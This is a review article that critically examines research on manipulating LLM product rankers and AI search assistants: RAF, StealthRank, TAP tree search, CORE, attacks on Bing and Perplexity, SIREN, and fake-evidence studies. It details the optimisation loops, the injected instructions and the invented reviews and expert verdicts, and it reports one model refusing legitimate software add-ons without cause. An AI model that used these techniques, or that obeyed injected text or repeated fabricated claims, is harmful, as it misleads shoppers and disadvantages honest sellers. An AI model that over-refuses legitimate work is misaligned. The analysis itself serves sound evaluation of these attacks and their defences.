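The 6% figure for the full objective understates how often the method produces banned words. It covers only texts from after iteration 1,000 that had ranked their product first. The earlier comparison used the final text for each product and found banned words in six out of ten, with the same rank and perplexity for this set-up. A seller posts one text, so the second figure is closer to the rate a keyword filter would encounter. The list of banned words is also short and leaves out "best", which appears in one of the texts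 produced under the strictest setting.

### How Rank Anything First writes a text

Xing and colleagues' method, RAF, works only with whole tokens. It adapts a technique from research on making chatbots answer forbidden requests. RAF starts with the product description and adds tokens after it one at a time. Unlike GCG, which can return to any position, RAF can't change a token once it has moved to the next.

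Each candidate token $x$ gets two losses. The target loss is the average cross-entropy of the product's name as the model's answer, given the description with the candidate added. The readability loss measures how unlikely the candidate is as the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}(x) = -\ln p(x \mid \text{description and text so far})$$

Choosing a token then takes these steps:

1. Put a random token in the open position.
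2. Compute the gradient of the target loss, which gives a rough estimate for every token in the vocabulary. One run of the model also gives the readability loss of every token.
3. Combine the two, with a weight of 300 on the gradient, and keep the best 512 tokens.
4. Run the model with each of the 512 in place and compute its exact target loss.
5. Combine the exact losses into one score per candidate, and draw a token at random in a way that favours low scores.
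6. Repeat from step 2 until the same candidate comes out best again or the score settles, then fix the token.

Nimase and colleagues ran RAF for 300 such steps per text, or about 154,000 exact checks.

Step 5 contains the main new idea. Xing and colleagues found that fixed weights made the search favour either rank or readability at every position, so they let the weight on readability vary with the model's certainty. Entropy, $H$, measures how widely the model spreads its prediction. It is 0 when one token is certain and reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. The weight is

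$$w_{\text{read}} = \beta \cdot \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

and RAF uses $\beta = 2$. At one quarter of the maximum entropy, the weight is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. At three quarters, it is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The target loss always has a weight of 40.

Suppose candidate A has a probability of 0.05 as the next token, which gives it a readability loss of 3.0, and its target loss is 0.60. Candidate B is a less natural word with a probability of 0.00005 and a readability loss of 9.9, but its target loss is only 0.40. Lower scores are better. With a readability weight of 1.5, A scores 40 × 0.60 + 1.5 × 3.0 = 28.5 and B scores 30.9, so A is the better choice. With a weight of 0.5, A scores 25.5 and B scores 21.0, so B is better.

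The idea is that an odd word stands out much more after "a cup of", where nearly everyone expects "coffee", than at the start of a new sentence. In practice, the weight probably varies less than the formula implies. For Llama-3.1, a quarter of the maximum entropy corresponds to an even choice among about 19 tokens, and three quarters to an even choice among about 6,800. Entropy is rarely that high in ordinary prose, so most positions will have a weight well above 1.

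### RAF's own results

Xing and colleagues used the same three catalogues and the same four models. They shuffled the whole list for every run, tested each product ten times, and gave 30 tokens each to RAF, StealthRank and STS. The table again averages over the catalogues.

| Ranker | RAF: rank | StealthRank: rank | STS: rank | RAF: perplexity | StealthRank: perplexity | STS: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
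| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 14 | 59 | 119 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 19 | 74 | 206 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 22 | 49 | 141 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 14 | 57 | 98 |

RAF had the best average rank with every model. Between 10% and 27% of its texts contained banned words, a share similar to StealthRank's in the same test.

These perplexities aren't comparable with those from StealthRank's own tests, because Tang and colleagues scored the added text alone, while Xing and colleagues scored the description and the added text together. For coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B, the perplexity for STS is about 2,206 for the added text alone and 151 for the combined text. Most of that gap could come from dilution. If a 65-token description has a perplexity of 15 and the 30 tokens after it have a perplexity of 2,206, the combined perplexity is only about 73. A platform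 that scores entire descriptions would therefore find gibberish much harder to detect than StealthRank's figures suggest, though it could score each sentence separately.

Removing RAF's readability loss worsened its rankings as well as its readability. With both losses, its average rank on Llama-3.1-8B was 3.69. With only the target loss, it was 5.01, and perplexity rose from 14 to 75. Xing and colleagues observed that without the readability loss, the shortlist changed so much between rounds that the search had trouble settling. Readable claims may also be good at moving a ranker, in which case restricting the search to readable text would lead it to better candidates. StealthRank's high-fluency setting also suggests that readability can help ranking.

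When RAF used only the readability loss, the average rank was 5.81. These texts serve as a control, because they were fluent and produced in the same way, but without the aim of raising the product. Extra words alone didn't help, and compared with this control, optimising for rank gained about two places in a list of ten. Longer texts did help once RAF was optimising for rank, though its ten-token texts already beat the 30-token texts of the other two methods.

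Many of RAF's texts would pass for normal product copy, but some are false. One describes a novel from the invented catalogue as a Pulitzer Prize winner, and another lists a memory card as included with a camera. Neither RAF nor StealthRank has a term that rewards truth, and a language model generating a likely continuation of a sales text can easily invent awards and accessories. People who compared the two methods' texts found RAF's more natural and more persuasive, but neither team asked people to compare its texts with unaltered descriptions.

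### Why StealthRank did so much worse in RAF's tests

In tests on the same coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B, products promoted with StealthRank had an average rank of 1.8 in the StealthRank paper and 7.34 in the RAF paper. The second figure is worse than the 5.5 expected if the descriptions were left unedited, but this doesn't prove the text did harm, because Xing and colleagues didn't measure the average rank of the unedited descriptions. Their appendix also gives some products rank 11 in a ten-item list, apparently because the model left them out, and a few omissions can raise an average quickly.

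Xing and colleagues say that earlier tests always placed the target item last, and that shuffling the items removes this bias. Placement can't explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues' figure of 1.8 already comes from a test with random placement.

A better explanation is how each team picked and tested its texts. StealthRank keeps the text that ranked best during the search, and Tang and colleagues then averaged over ten trials, one for each product. With so many texts to choose from and so little retesting, a text can succeed by luck. Luck plays a large part in their own examples, where changing a single word in one text dropped a coffee machine from first place out of the answer entirely, and the same happened with a camera.

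Xing and colleagues attribute StealthRank's worse results to the step that turns scores into words. They report that as the search continues, its energy keeps falling but the decoded text often gets worse. In one example, the text for a book ranked it seventh at the start, first after 299 iterations and ninth after 999, when the text was little more than disconnected words. This probably explains part of the decline, but STS's ranking also worsened, from 3.6 to 5.85 on the same coffee machines, and STS has no such step. Something in the tests must have changed the results for both methods.

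Rivalry between teams is an unlikely cause, since Xiyang Hu co-wrote both papers. Hu also co-wrote the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues, in which StealthRank and RAF both improved rankings only slightly under a ranking prompt that neither had used in its search.

### Where RAF's texts fail

Xing and colleagues tested whether the texts transfer by optimising some for cameras on Llama-3.1-8B and trying them on other rankers. RAF kept nearly all of its advantage on the three small open models, with average ranks between 3.32 and 3.92, compared with 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B. StealthRank's average rank worsened from 5.20 to as much as 6.71. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to RAF's readable language, which should affect every model in much the same way, whereas the effect of an odd string may be specific to one model.

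On GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model from late 2025, RAF's average rank was 5.76 and StealthRank's was 5.95. Xing and colleagues call this partial effectiveness and don't claim that RAF works reliably on closed models. Even "partial" seems too strong, because 5.76 is slightly worse than the average rank of 5.5 they expect without any added text.

RAF also fails in two typical ways on the models it was built for. When Llama assigns very high probability to one continuation of a description, the readability loss dominates and RAF produces a pleasant sentence that doesn't affect the ranking, such as a list of things one might film with the camera. When the target loss dominates, RAF tends to reuse the same few phrases for different products. For example, it added "stainless steel body" to the descriptions of both an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker. These phrases look harmless in a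 single listing, but Xing and colleagues point out that a platform could expose them with a simple search for repeated phrases across its catalogue.

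## Text found by querying the ranker

Texts that RAF optimised on a small open model brought no clear gain on GPT-5.1. A seller who wants to influence a closed model can instead have another LLM write the text and revise it according to where the closed model ranks the product. Because an LLM writes every version, the text is fluent and the search needs no readability term.

The simplest method of this kind, the zero-shot method that Nimase and colleagues test, uses no feedback from the ranker. An LLM gets the product's name and description and writes one natural-sounding snippet of under 50 tokens. A method that queries the ranker is worth the extra queries only if its text works better than this snippet.

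### Tree search

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, adapted tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues had developed to make chatbots answer forbidden requests. It is the tree search that Tang and colleagues later compared with StealthRank, and it works as follows:

1. **Proposal.** An attacking LLM reads the product's page and writes three starting texts.
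2. **Expansion.** For each surviving text, it comments on what went wrong and writes a new version. It does this three times in parallel, with the earlier attempts on that branch, their scores and the ranker's answers in view.
3. **Scoring.** A program adds each new text to the product's page, and the ranker answers the shopper's request twice, with the pages in random order. With eight products, a first place scores 8, a second place 7 and an omission 0. The text's score is the average of the two.
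4. **Pruning.** The search keeps the five best texts and returns to step 2, for up to five rounds. It stops early if a text averages more than 7.

Mehrotra and colleagues needed another LLM to judge whether a chatbot's answer counted as a success and whether each attempt had stayed on topic. Pfrommer and colleagues dropped both judgements because a program can read a product's rank directly from the answer.

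The first round tests nine texts and each later round at most 15. A full search therefore tests at most 69 texts and needs at most 138 answers from the ranker, whereas a GCG search can take hundreds of thousands of model runs. All the experiments in the study cost about $515 in fees.

Two answers are weak evidence that a text works, though. Suppose a text puts the product first in 40% of answers, second in 20% and lower in the rest. The text averages more than 7 only if the product comes first in both answers, or first in one and second in the other, which happens 32% of the time. In a round of 15 such texts, at least one will almost certainly pass. Pfrommer and colleagues used two answers to save money, and they expect a company with only a few pages to promote would spend more.

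### What the ranker responds to before an attack

Pfrommer and colleagues built a dataset called RAGDOLL, named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from retrieved documents. It covers 50 kinds of product, from shampoo to lawn mowers, with 1,147 pages from manufacturers' sites. Their experiments used eight brands of each kind and one page per brand, cut to 1,000 characters.

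A product may rank well because of its name, its page or its place in the list. To separate these effects, the experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each page for every other product of its kind, changing only the brand and model names. The rankers then received random pairings of names and pages in random order, 80 times for each kind of product.

Pfrommer and colleagues measured each influence with an F-statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. When they group the scores by product name, a value near 1 means the name makes no real difference, while a large value means some names consistently rank higher than others, whatever page comes with them.

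The rankers responded very differently to product names, pages and list position. Names strongly influenced GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, perhaps because many of the products appeared in their training data. The pages had very little influence on GPT-4 Turbo. Mixtral 8x22B depended heavily on list position, with a median F-statistic of about 127, and all the models tended to favour products near the start. The balance of these influences also varied with the kind of product. Among tablets, GPT-4 Turbo ranked Samsung's highly with almost any page, but the page from Chuwi, a much less prominent brand, lowered the rank of nearly every product it was paired with.

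These results suggest that GPT-4 Turbo is hard to manipulate, since a seller can edit the product's page but can't give the product a famous name.

### How far the texts moved products

Pfrommer and colleagues then tried to promote the product with the lowest average score in each of the 50 categories. The table also gives each gain as NRG, which here is the gain divided by seven. The last column compares the gain with the distance between the product's starting average and first place.

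| Ranker | Average places gained | NRG | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 0.86 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 0.71 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 0.59 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 0.48 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 0.41 | 54% |

On GPT-4 Turbo, these texts raised the typical product from about seventh place to about second, even though differences between ordinary pages had little effect on the model's rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it sensitive to anything that resembles an instruction, wherever it appears.

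That explanation fits the texts the search found. The published examples contain a direct command to rank the product first, surrounded by claims that it beats every rival. These texts are mostly indirect prompt injection in fluent English, which a keyword filter would catch easily. The study doesn't compare them with texts that only praise the product, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the commands.

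The gains also depend on the search component still retrieving the edited page. Retrieval systems often compare texts by turning them into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Using one such system, Pfrommer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.93 between a page and its edited version, compared with 0.47 between two unrelated pages from the dataset. The search component would therefore probably still find the edited page.

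### Transfer to a production search engine

The last row of the table comes from a test on Sonar Large Online, a model with web access from the search company Perplexity. Pfrommer and colleagues inserted each text they had found with GPT-4 Turbo at 15 points in a copy of the product's page, and put the copies on their own server under random addresses. They gave Sonar the addresses and asked for a ranking. The products still rose by almost three places, even though the researchers couldn't see how Perplexity's software fetched and processed the pages.

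Unlike a real search, the test used pages chosen by the researchers and ranking instructions they had written. Perplexity's public search tool finds most of its own sources and has its own instructions, but it had no interface for automated testing, so the researchers tested it by hand with one Smeg blender in May 2024. Given the unedited page and two rivals' pages, the tool tended not to recommend any of the three blenders. With the edited page, it consistently recommended the Smeg, and two of the answers repeated a sentence from the added text word for word. The added text therefore very likely caused the recommendation, but a test of one blender can't show how often the attack would succeed.

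### CORE's two routes

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present CORE, a method that appends text to a product's information. They find this text in two ways.

The first is a shadow model, an open model that stands in for the closed one. A gradient search on Llama-3.1-8B starts with a string of 20 exclamation marks, adjusts the numbers that represent it over 2,000 steps, and then replaces them with the nearest real tokens. As with StealthRank, this conversion is inexact. The average cosine similarity between the optimised numbers and those of the final text was 0.81, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The resulting text is gibberish, which Jin and colleagues call string content.

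They also prove a result about how well this method transfers from the shadow model to the closed one. If the search reaches a probability *p* of first place on the shadow model, and the two models' scores for the same content differ by at most $\delta$, the probability on the closed model is at least roughly $p\,e^{-\delta}$. With *p* at 0.8 and $\delta$ at 0.5, this lower bound is about 0.49. The proof covers the numbers before they are converted into tokens and assumes that the gradient stays useful until the search reaches its goal, so it can't be used to predict how well a finished string will perform.

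The second route is a loop in which a generator reads the shopper's query, the whole product list and the target item, then writes a draft. The ranker ranks the list with the draft added. An optimiser compares the result with the desired ranking and revises the draft if they differ. Unlike tree search, the loop works on one draft at a time. It took an average of 3.1 to 4.6 rounds and cost 1 to 5.5 cents per product, depending on the model. In the main experiments, the same model served as generator, optimiser and ranker.

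The loop produces two kinds of text. Reasoning content compares the products step by step and concludes that the target item is the best choice. Review content imitates a customer who has bought the product and tried the alternatives. In the published example, an invented customer claims to have tested an air fryer for six months and found several named rivals worse. The two styles may differ less than their names suggest, since the published examples share nearly all their section headings and both make unsupported comparisons with named competitors.

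### ProductBench and the headline figures

Jin and colleagues tested CORE on ProductBench, a benchmark they built from Amazon listings. It has 15 categories with 200 products each, and every product comes with the top ten results from Amazon's search. The target item was always the last of the ten. They report that CORE moved it into the top five in 91.4% of cases, into the top three in 86.6% and to first place in 80.3%.

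The next table gives first-place rates for Home & Kitchen, along with two of the rival methods that Jin and colleagues tested.

| Ranker | Reasoning | Review | String | RAF | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 79.0% | 33.0% | 44.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 83.5% | 31.0% | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| Claude 4 | 83.5% | 82.0% | 34.0% | 48.5% | 34.5% |
| Grok 3 | 77.0% | 78.5% | 30.5% | 41.0% | 29.5% |

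All three headline figures equal the average of reasoning and review content over the four models in Home & Kitchen alone. The abstract incorrectly describes them as averages over all 15 categories, and the conclusion incorrectly attributes them to the best strategy. Taking the better of the two content types for each model would give 81.6% for first place. The error matters little, because the rates in other categories are similar or slightly higher.

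The baseline is a bigger problem. It is 0% for every model in every category, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that LLMs largely follow the order in which they receive the products. But they also state that their baseline is "the original ranking". If that means Amazon's order, the tenth product is outside the top five by definition, and the 0% is not evidence about the LLMs. If it means the LLM's own ranking before the edit, then none of the four models ever lifted a last-placed product into the top five. That would be remarkable, and hard to reconcile with their own account of position bias, in which the chance that an average product at position $k$ comes first is roughly $e^{-\lambda k}$. With their illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.3, the tenth product has a 5% chance, or about ten first places in a category of 200.

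Chance alone would put a product first in only 10% of ten-item lists, so a faulty baseline can't explain a rate of 80%. The experiment doesn't show which part of the method produced the rise, because it has no comparison with a single draft written without feedback or with neutral text of the same length. *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*, a guide from the same University of Illinois research group, advises sellers to repeat their runs and report the difference from a baseline. The university's project page for CORE mentions TopCited.AI, a GEO platform that grew out of the group's work, so the group may have a commercial interest in the method.

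Choosing the last product makes the task harder in some ways and easier in others. Position bias works against that product, and it has the most room to rise, but the tenth result in an Amazon search is usually a reasonable product. Pfrommer and colleagues promoted the product that the ranker had placed lowest, which may be harder. Neither study shows what a seller in fourth place would gain.

Other features of the design help the attacker. The generator sees the exact query and the same nine rival listings that the ranker will receive, whereas a real seller has to write one description for many queries and for rivals that change. The ranker is also instructed to use only the information in the list, which should weaken the advantage that well-known names had in RAGDOLL. Search Engine Journal's *How Researchers Reverse-Engineered LLMs For A Ranking Experiment* notes that the researchers supplied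 the product lists themselves and did not test live search or the companies' consumer apps.

### Differences between models and methods

Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Claude 4 respond more to reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 respond more to reviews. Their results for GPT-4o only partly support this. Reasoning did better in Home & Kitchen, Tools and Electronics, but reviews produced more first places in nine of the ten categories from Beauty & Personal Care to Industrial & Scientific. Each category has 200 products, so a gap of two percentage points is only four products. The advantage of reviews is clearer for Gemini, at six points in Home & Kitchen and seven in Tools.

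CORE's lead over other methods is partly a result of how Jin and colleagues ran the comparison. They optimised the texts for STS, StealthRank, RAF and tree search on Llama-3.1-8B and then tested them on the closed models, whereas CORE's reasoning and review texts came from a loop that queried the closed model itself. Tree search can also query a closed model directly, but it didn't in this comparison. Its low score of 34% on GPT-4o therefore measures only how well its texts transfer from a small model, and isn't evidence that CORE's loop is the better search procedure.

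A fairer comparison is with CORE texts that were also transferred between models. When Jin and colleagues wrote texts for GPT-4o and used them on the other three models, reasoning content put the product first in 55% to 63% of cases and review content in 58% to 68%. These rates are well above RAF's 41% to 48.5% on the same models, but GPT-4o is a much stronger writer than Llama-3.1-8B, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

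The rival methods did surprisingly well in this test. Gibberish from a small open model put a last-placed product first on GPT-4o about a third of the time. In the benchmark by Nimase and colleagues, by contrast, gibberish optimised on Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing on Llama-3.1-8B itself once the ranking prompt changed. RAF put products first in 44% of cases on GPT-4o, but showed no clear gain on GPT-5.1 in its own paper. These studies used different models and prompts, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that rankings were unusually easy to change in ProductBench and that CORE's success rates would be lower elsewhere.

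Rates would also fall if several sellers used the method. Jin and colleagues gave each of three products a different kind of text and varied their order. GPT-4o ranked the product with the review text first in 58% of trials when it was listed third, after the product with the string and then the one with the reasoning text. When the other two swapped places, this fell to 26.5%. The order of the products therefore still mattered a great deal when all of them carried added text.

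### Why an argument or a testimonial might work

A ranker that explains its recommendations needs material on each product. Pfrommer and colleagues, for example, instructed theirs to write a paragraph summarising each product's page. A specification sheet lists the capacity and the number of settings, but rarely includes reasons why the product is better than the others. Reasoning content already compares the products in the language of a recommendation. A passage that argues for one product therefore makes the ranker more likely to output both the product's name and the matching justification. The most direct example is the sentence that Perplexity's tool repeated word for word.

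Ranking also depends on comparisons, and in an ordinary list no seller's text mentions competing products. Adding text that criticises rivals by name may lower their rankings as well as raise the target item's.

A testimonial offers a different kind of information because it appears to come from someone with no reason to exaggerate. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, tested eight common promotional devices on four AI models and found that only product ratings consistently influenced the models in much the same way they influence people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. Ratings and testimonials both report other buyers' experience, which may be why review content works. Unlike a review inside a seller's description, though, a rating usually summarises many buyers' scores collected by the platform.

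Trust in buyers can't fully explain this, though. Jin and colleagues also used CORE to promote passages in answer to general search queries, where customer reviews make little sense. Review content still put the target passage first in 76% of cases on GPT-4o, and reasoning content did so in 80%. The generator knows the query in these tests, so its texts may work simply because they repeat the query's terms and state that the item answers it. Jin and colleagues did not test a text of the same length with the same terms but no argument, which would help to separate the explanations.

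### Human ratings and simple filters

Jin and colleagues had 20 people rate samples for fluency from 1 to 5 and judge whether each was manipulated. They also measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small and much older model.

| Text | Fluency | Judged manipulated | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.7 | 12.0% | about 31 |
| Review | 4.6 | 18.4% | about 32 |
| Reasoning | 3.7 | 62.1% | about 72 |
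| String | 1.2 | 98.5% | about 1,520 |

The raters suspected review content only slightly more often than unedited text. Some of the reported percentages are not whole numbers, though they should be if each person saw five samples of each kind, which would give 100 judgements per kind. Either the number of judgements was different or some figures contain errors. The raters judged samples on fluency and signs of manipulation, and could not check whether the supposed customer had ever owned an air fryer.

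In an appendix, Jin and colleagues test three filters. One removes text with a perplexity above 50, another looks for 20 words and phrases typical of written-out reasoning, and the third removes very long text. The table shows how often GPT-4o still ranked the target item first in Home & Kitchen.

| Filter | Reasoning | Review | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| Perplexity | 3.5% | 72.5% | 0.0% |
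| Phrases | 16.0% | 56.0% | 33.0% |
| Length | 31.0% | 62.0% | 33.0% |

The perplexity filter stops nearly all the reasoning content but hardly affects reviews. The length filter's result is puzzling. Jin and colleagues give its limit as 4,000 words, but their published examples have only a few hundred, so it should have removed almost nothing. Perhaps the limit was in characters, or the typical text was far longer than the examples.

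The phrase filter's list includes "first", "next" and "then", which an honest seller could easily use when explaining how to assemble a tent. Jin and colleagues measured how much of the manipulation survived each filter, but not how many honest descriptions the phrase filter would remove.

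## Manipulating assistants that read live web pages

The lists in ProductBench were fixed and always included the target item. A deployed assistant has to find the seller's page first, and the other pages it reads can change from one search to the next. An edit that works on a fixed list could fail for either reason.

### Attacks on Bing, Perplexity and plugins

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked commercial systems directly. They put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own website, added manipulative text to some of them, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. They call the method a preference manipulation attack. Most of their texts gave the model instructions, but the term also covers misleading claims without instructions.

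In one test, Bing compared invented cameras with real ones from Nikon or Fujifilm. Without an attack, it recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers and the real one in 57.9%. The attack raised the invented camera's rate to 59.4%. The real camera's rate did not change, which is possible because Bing could recommend both. The attack did reduce recommendations of a competitor that was also invented. Without an attack, Bing recommended both invented cameras every time. When one camera's page carried an attack, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other.

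New pages rank poorly in ordinary search, so the requests in these tests named the researchers' website. To test whether an attack could work without that help, Nestaas and colleagues used two established pages about their own laboratory, both among the top five results for its domain name. They added a footnote to the laboratory's GitHub page calling that page the only reliable source on the group's work. Bing, Perplexity and GPT-4o all drew on the footnote when asked about the laboratory, and Bing and Perplexity often left out its main website, the top result in a traditional search engine. The attack worked in a real search, although few other pages compete for that query.

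Assistants can also choose between plugins, outside services such as a news feed or a flight search. The model chooses by reading descriptions that the plugins' makers write, much as an LLM ranker reads product descriptions. With GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, a manipulated description made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as its rivals. Ordinary praise had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims worked even without explicit instructions to the model. On the search engines, explicit instructions worked best. When several competitors attacked at once, they could all end up worse off than if none had.

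The text does not have to be on the page it promotes. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one page to try to make Bing cite only an invented newspaper, which had its own page. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% for direct attacks, but in 80% of the successes Bing never mentioned the page that carried the instruction.

Microsoft changed Bing after the researchers reported the problem, so these results can't be reproduced exactly. It is also hard to attribute a change in rank to a particular edit on any live system, because search results change from day to day and outsiders can't see exactly what text the model received.

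### How SIREN tests edits to real pages

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, avoid this problem by capturing live pages once and reusing them. Their method works as follows:

1. **Capture.** The target model searches the web for a request such as the five best restaurants in a city. The researchers fetch and store the full text of the pages it finds.
2. **Edit.** An attacking LLM edits one stored page that mentions the target item, here a real business. Each trial allows only one of 23 techniques, such as inserting a ranked list.
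3. **Replay.** The target model receives all the stored pages in their original order, in the format for search results, and answers the request.
4. **Feedback.** A judging LLM reads the business's rank from the answer. The attacking LLM sees the answer and the rank, then writes a new set of edits for a clean copy of the page. The trial ends when the business comes first or after 20 attempts.

The loop comes from PAIR, a method for making chatbots answer forbidden requests, and like CORE's loop it follows a single line of revisions.

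The target models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered four requests, about restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza. The business was missing from the original answer in seven of the eight combinations of request and model, and came last of three in the other. Caville and colleagues tried all 23 techniques on the first two requests, then eight of the most successful on the other two.

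The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%), but that rate gives extra weight to techniques that had already done well. The rate was 43% when every technique was tried and 69% when the eight selected techniques were tried on new requests.

As a control, Caville and colleagues replayed the unedited pages 20 times for each combination, and the business came first in none of the 160 answers. Attacks also had up to 20 attempts, so luck couldn't explain their successes. They did not test neutral additions, so some of the gain could come from mentioning the business more often.

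The next table shows how often the business had reached first place after a given number of attempts.

| Trials | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 124 | 9.7% | 32.3% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Haiku 4.5, all techniques | 13.0% | 39.1% | 47.8% | 60.9% |
| Sonnet 5, all techniques | 0.0% | 4.3% | 17.4% | 26.1% |

In the Sonnet trials that covered every technique, the first edit never worked. More attempts helped a lot, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from trying again.

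Caville and colleagues tested each of the 62 winning edits in ten fresh sessions to check that the wins were not luck. The business came first in 80.5% of these replays (93.6% for Haiku and 58.3% for Sonnet). When an edit failed on Haiku, the business usually stayed in the top three, whereas Sonnet more often dropped it from the list. Counting the trials that never found a winning edit, the chance that a trial would produce an edit that put the business first in a later session was about 59% for Haiku and 22% for Sonnet.

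That comparison is rough because the two models had usually read different pages. For vegan pizza, Caville and colleagues also tested edits on both models with the same pages. Edits developed on Haiku put the business first on Sonnet in only 17.5% of replays, while edits developed on Sonnet put it first on Haiku every time. A seller might therefore do better to optimise against the model that is harder to manipulate, though this result comes from one request and only six Sonnet edits.

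### Claims worked better than instructions

Some of SIREN's techniques insert claims, such as an invented expert verdict or a list of editors' favourites with the business at the top. Others insert instructions that imitate the operator's commands. Caville and colleagues compared the two types when placed in the same parts of a page, using the trials that covered all the techniques.

| Location of the text | Claims: mean NRG | Instructions: mean NRG |
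|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link and image labels | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Link and image labels, in encoded form | 0.500 | 0.375 |

In visible text, claims put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, and instructions did so in 2 of 12. These NRG values use the best rank from up to 20 attempts, so they are not comparable with the score of a single finished text. They also barely distinguish first place from second. A business missing from a list of five counts as sixth, so moving up to second gains four places, which already earns the maximum score of 1.

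One of the three instruction techniques in visible text only told the model to avoid a rival, which was unlikely to put the target item first. Excluding that technique, the average for instructions is still only about 0.28.

Sonnet sometimes flagged the instructions as an attack and named the page they came from. It had less reason to flag a claim, because its task was to summarise what pages say about businesses. Developers have since trained models to resist instructions in web pages, which may also explain why instructions worked best in the earlier Bing tests but not in this one.

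In one trial on Sonnet, the attacking LLM began with general boasts about a tour operator, which earned it an honourable mention at best. On the seventh attempt, the attacker added invented review counts and a ranking attributed to a review platform, copying the kind of evidence Sonnet had cited for rival operators. The operator rose to second, but Sonnet still presented the platform ranking as the operator's own claim. Repeating the claim across many links then knocked the operator off the list. On the ninth attempt, with fewer repetitions, the operator reached first place, and Sonnet reported the invented statistics as fact.

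SIREN allowed false claims, and nobody tested whether true ones would work as well. In six of the eight combinations, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, which a seller would not normally control. The study also covers only one provider, Anthropic, because Caville and colleagues needed an interface that would return the text of fetched pages and accept edited copies as search results, and they found no other provider that offered both.

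### Fake evidence across several pages

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, found a similar contrast in a larger set of models. They tested 13 as search agents, which decide what to look up and can search again before answering. The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three search results with pages promoting a particular product or service, and counted the manipulation as successful when the final answer recommended it.

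The overall success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average across the models, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time, and a single page made to look like it came from an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time. The rate was 24.8% for three apparently independent pages that agreed, and 37.2% for three pages linked by citations.

Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two agreeing pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same source brought no such gain. An attacker who controls several websites therefore has a clear advantage over a seller who can edit only one description.

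The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was low partly because it often flagged the invented pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the others. But it also rejected legitimate software when no attack was present. In eight of ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, it rejected the program or its add-ons.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, got very different results with another kind of fake page. They took real search results and replaced the leading brand's name with an invented one, leaving the rest of each page unchanged, so the invented product appeared with a real product's reviews. When the top three results were altered, the 12 models tested recommended the invented product in 13.3% to 73.8% of answers. For the two most vulnerable models, one altered page was enough to get the product recommended in 27% of cases if it was the first result,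 but a single page in any lower position had almost no effect.

The models tested in both studies rank in nearly opposite order of vulnerability. Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest to manipulate in the tests by Chen and colleagues and the hardest in those by Luo and Chen. The manipulation success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.0% in the first study and 49.8% in the second. Luo and Chen used mostly Chinese pages and everyday purchases, and their models could not search again. Their fake pages were also real reviews with one name changed, which may have left far fewer signs of manipulation for a model to detect. A low success rate in one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model resists manipulation in general.

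### What gets lost before the model writes its answer

In SIREN and both of these studies, the model always receives the manipulated page. In a real system, the search component, or retriever, has to find the page first. A reranker, often another LLM, may then reorder the retrieved pages and pass only the top few to the generator, the model that writes the answer. An edit to the page can change the outcome at each stage.

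*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with real Amazon listings. The retriever chose ten products, the reranker kept five of them, and the generator recommended three. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did the reranking and the recommending. Before the edit, the target item ranked last of the ten.

Each attack went through two tests. In the fixed test, the target product, with its edited description, was always among the ten candidates. In the full test, it was a candidate only if the retriever selected it. The table averages over two retrievers, one that matches words and one that compares texts by meaning. The last two columns show how often the target product appeared among the three recommendations.

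| Method | Still retrieved in full test | Recommended in fixed test | Recommended in full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| CORE, review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
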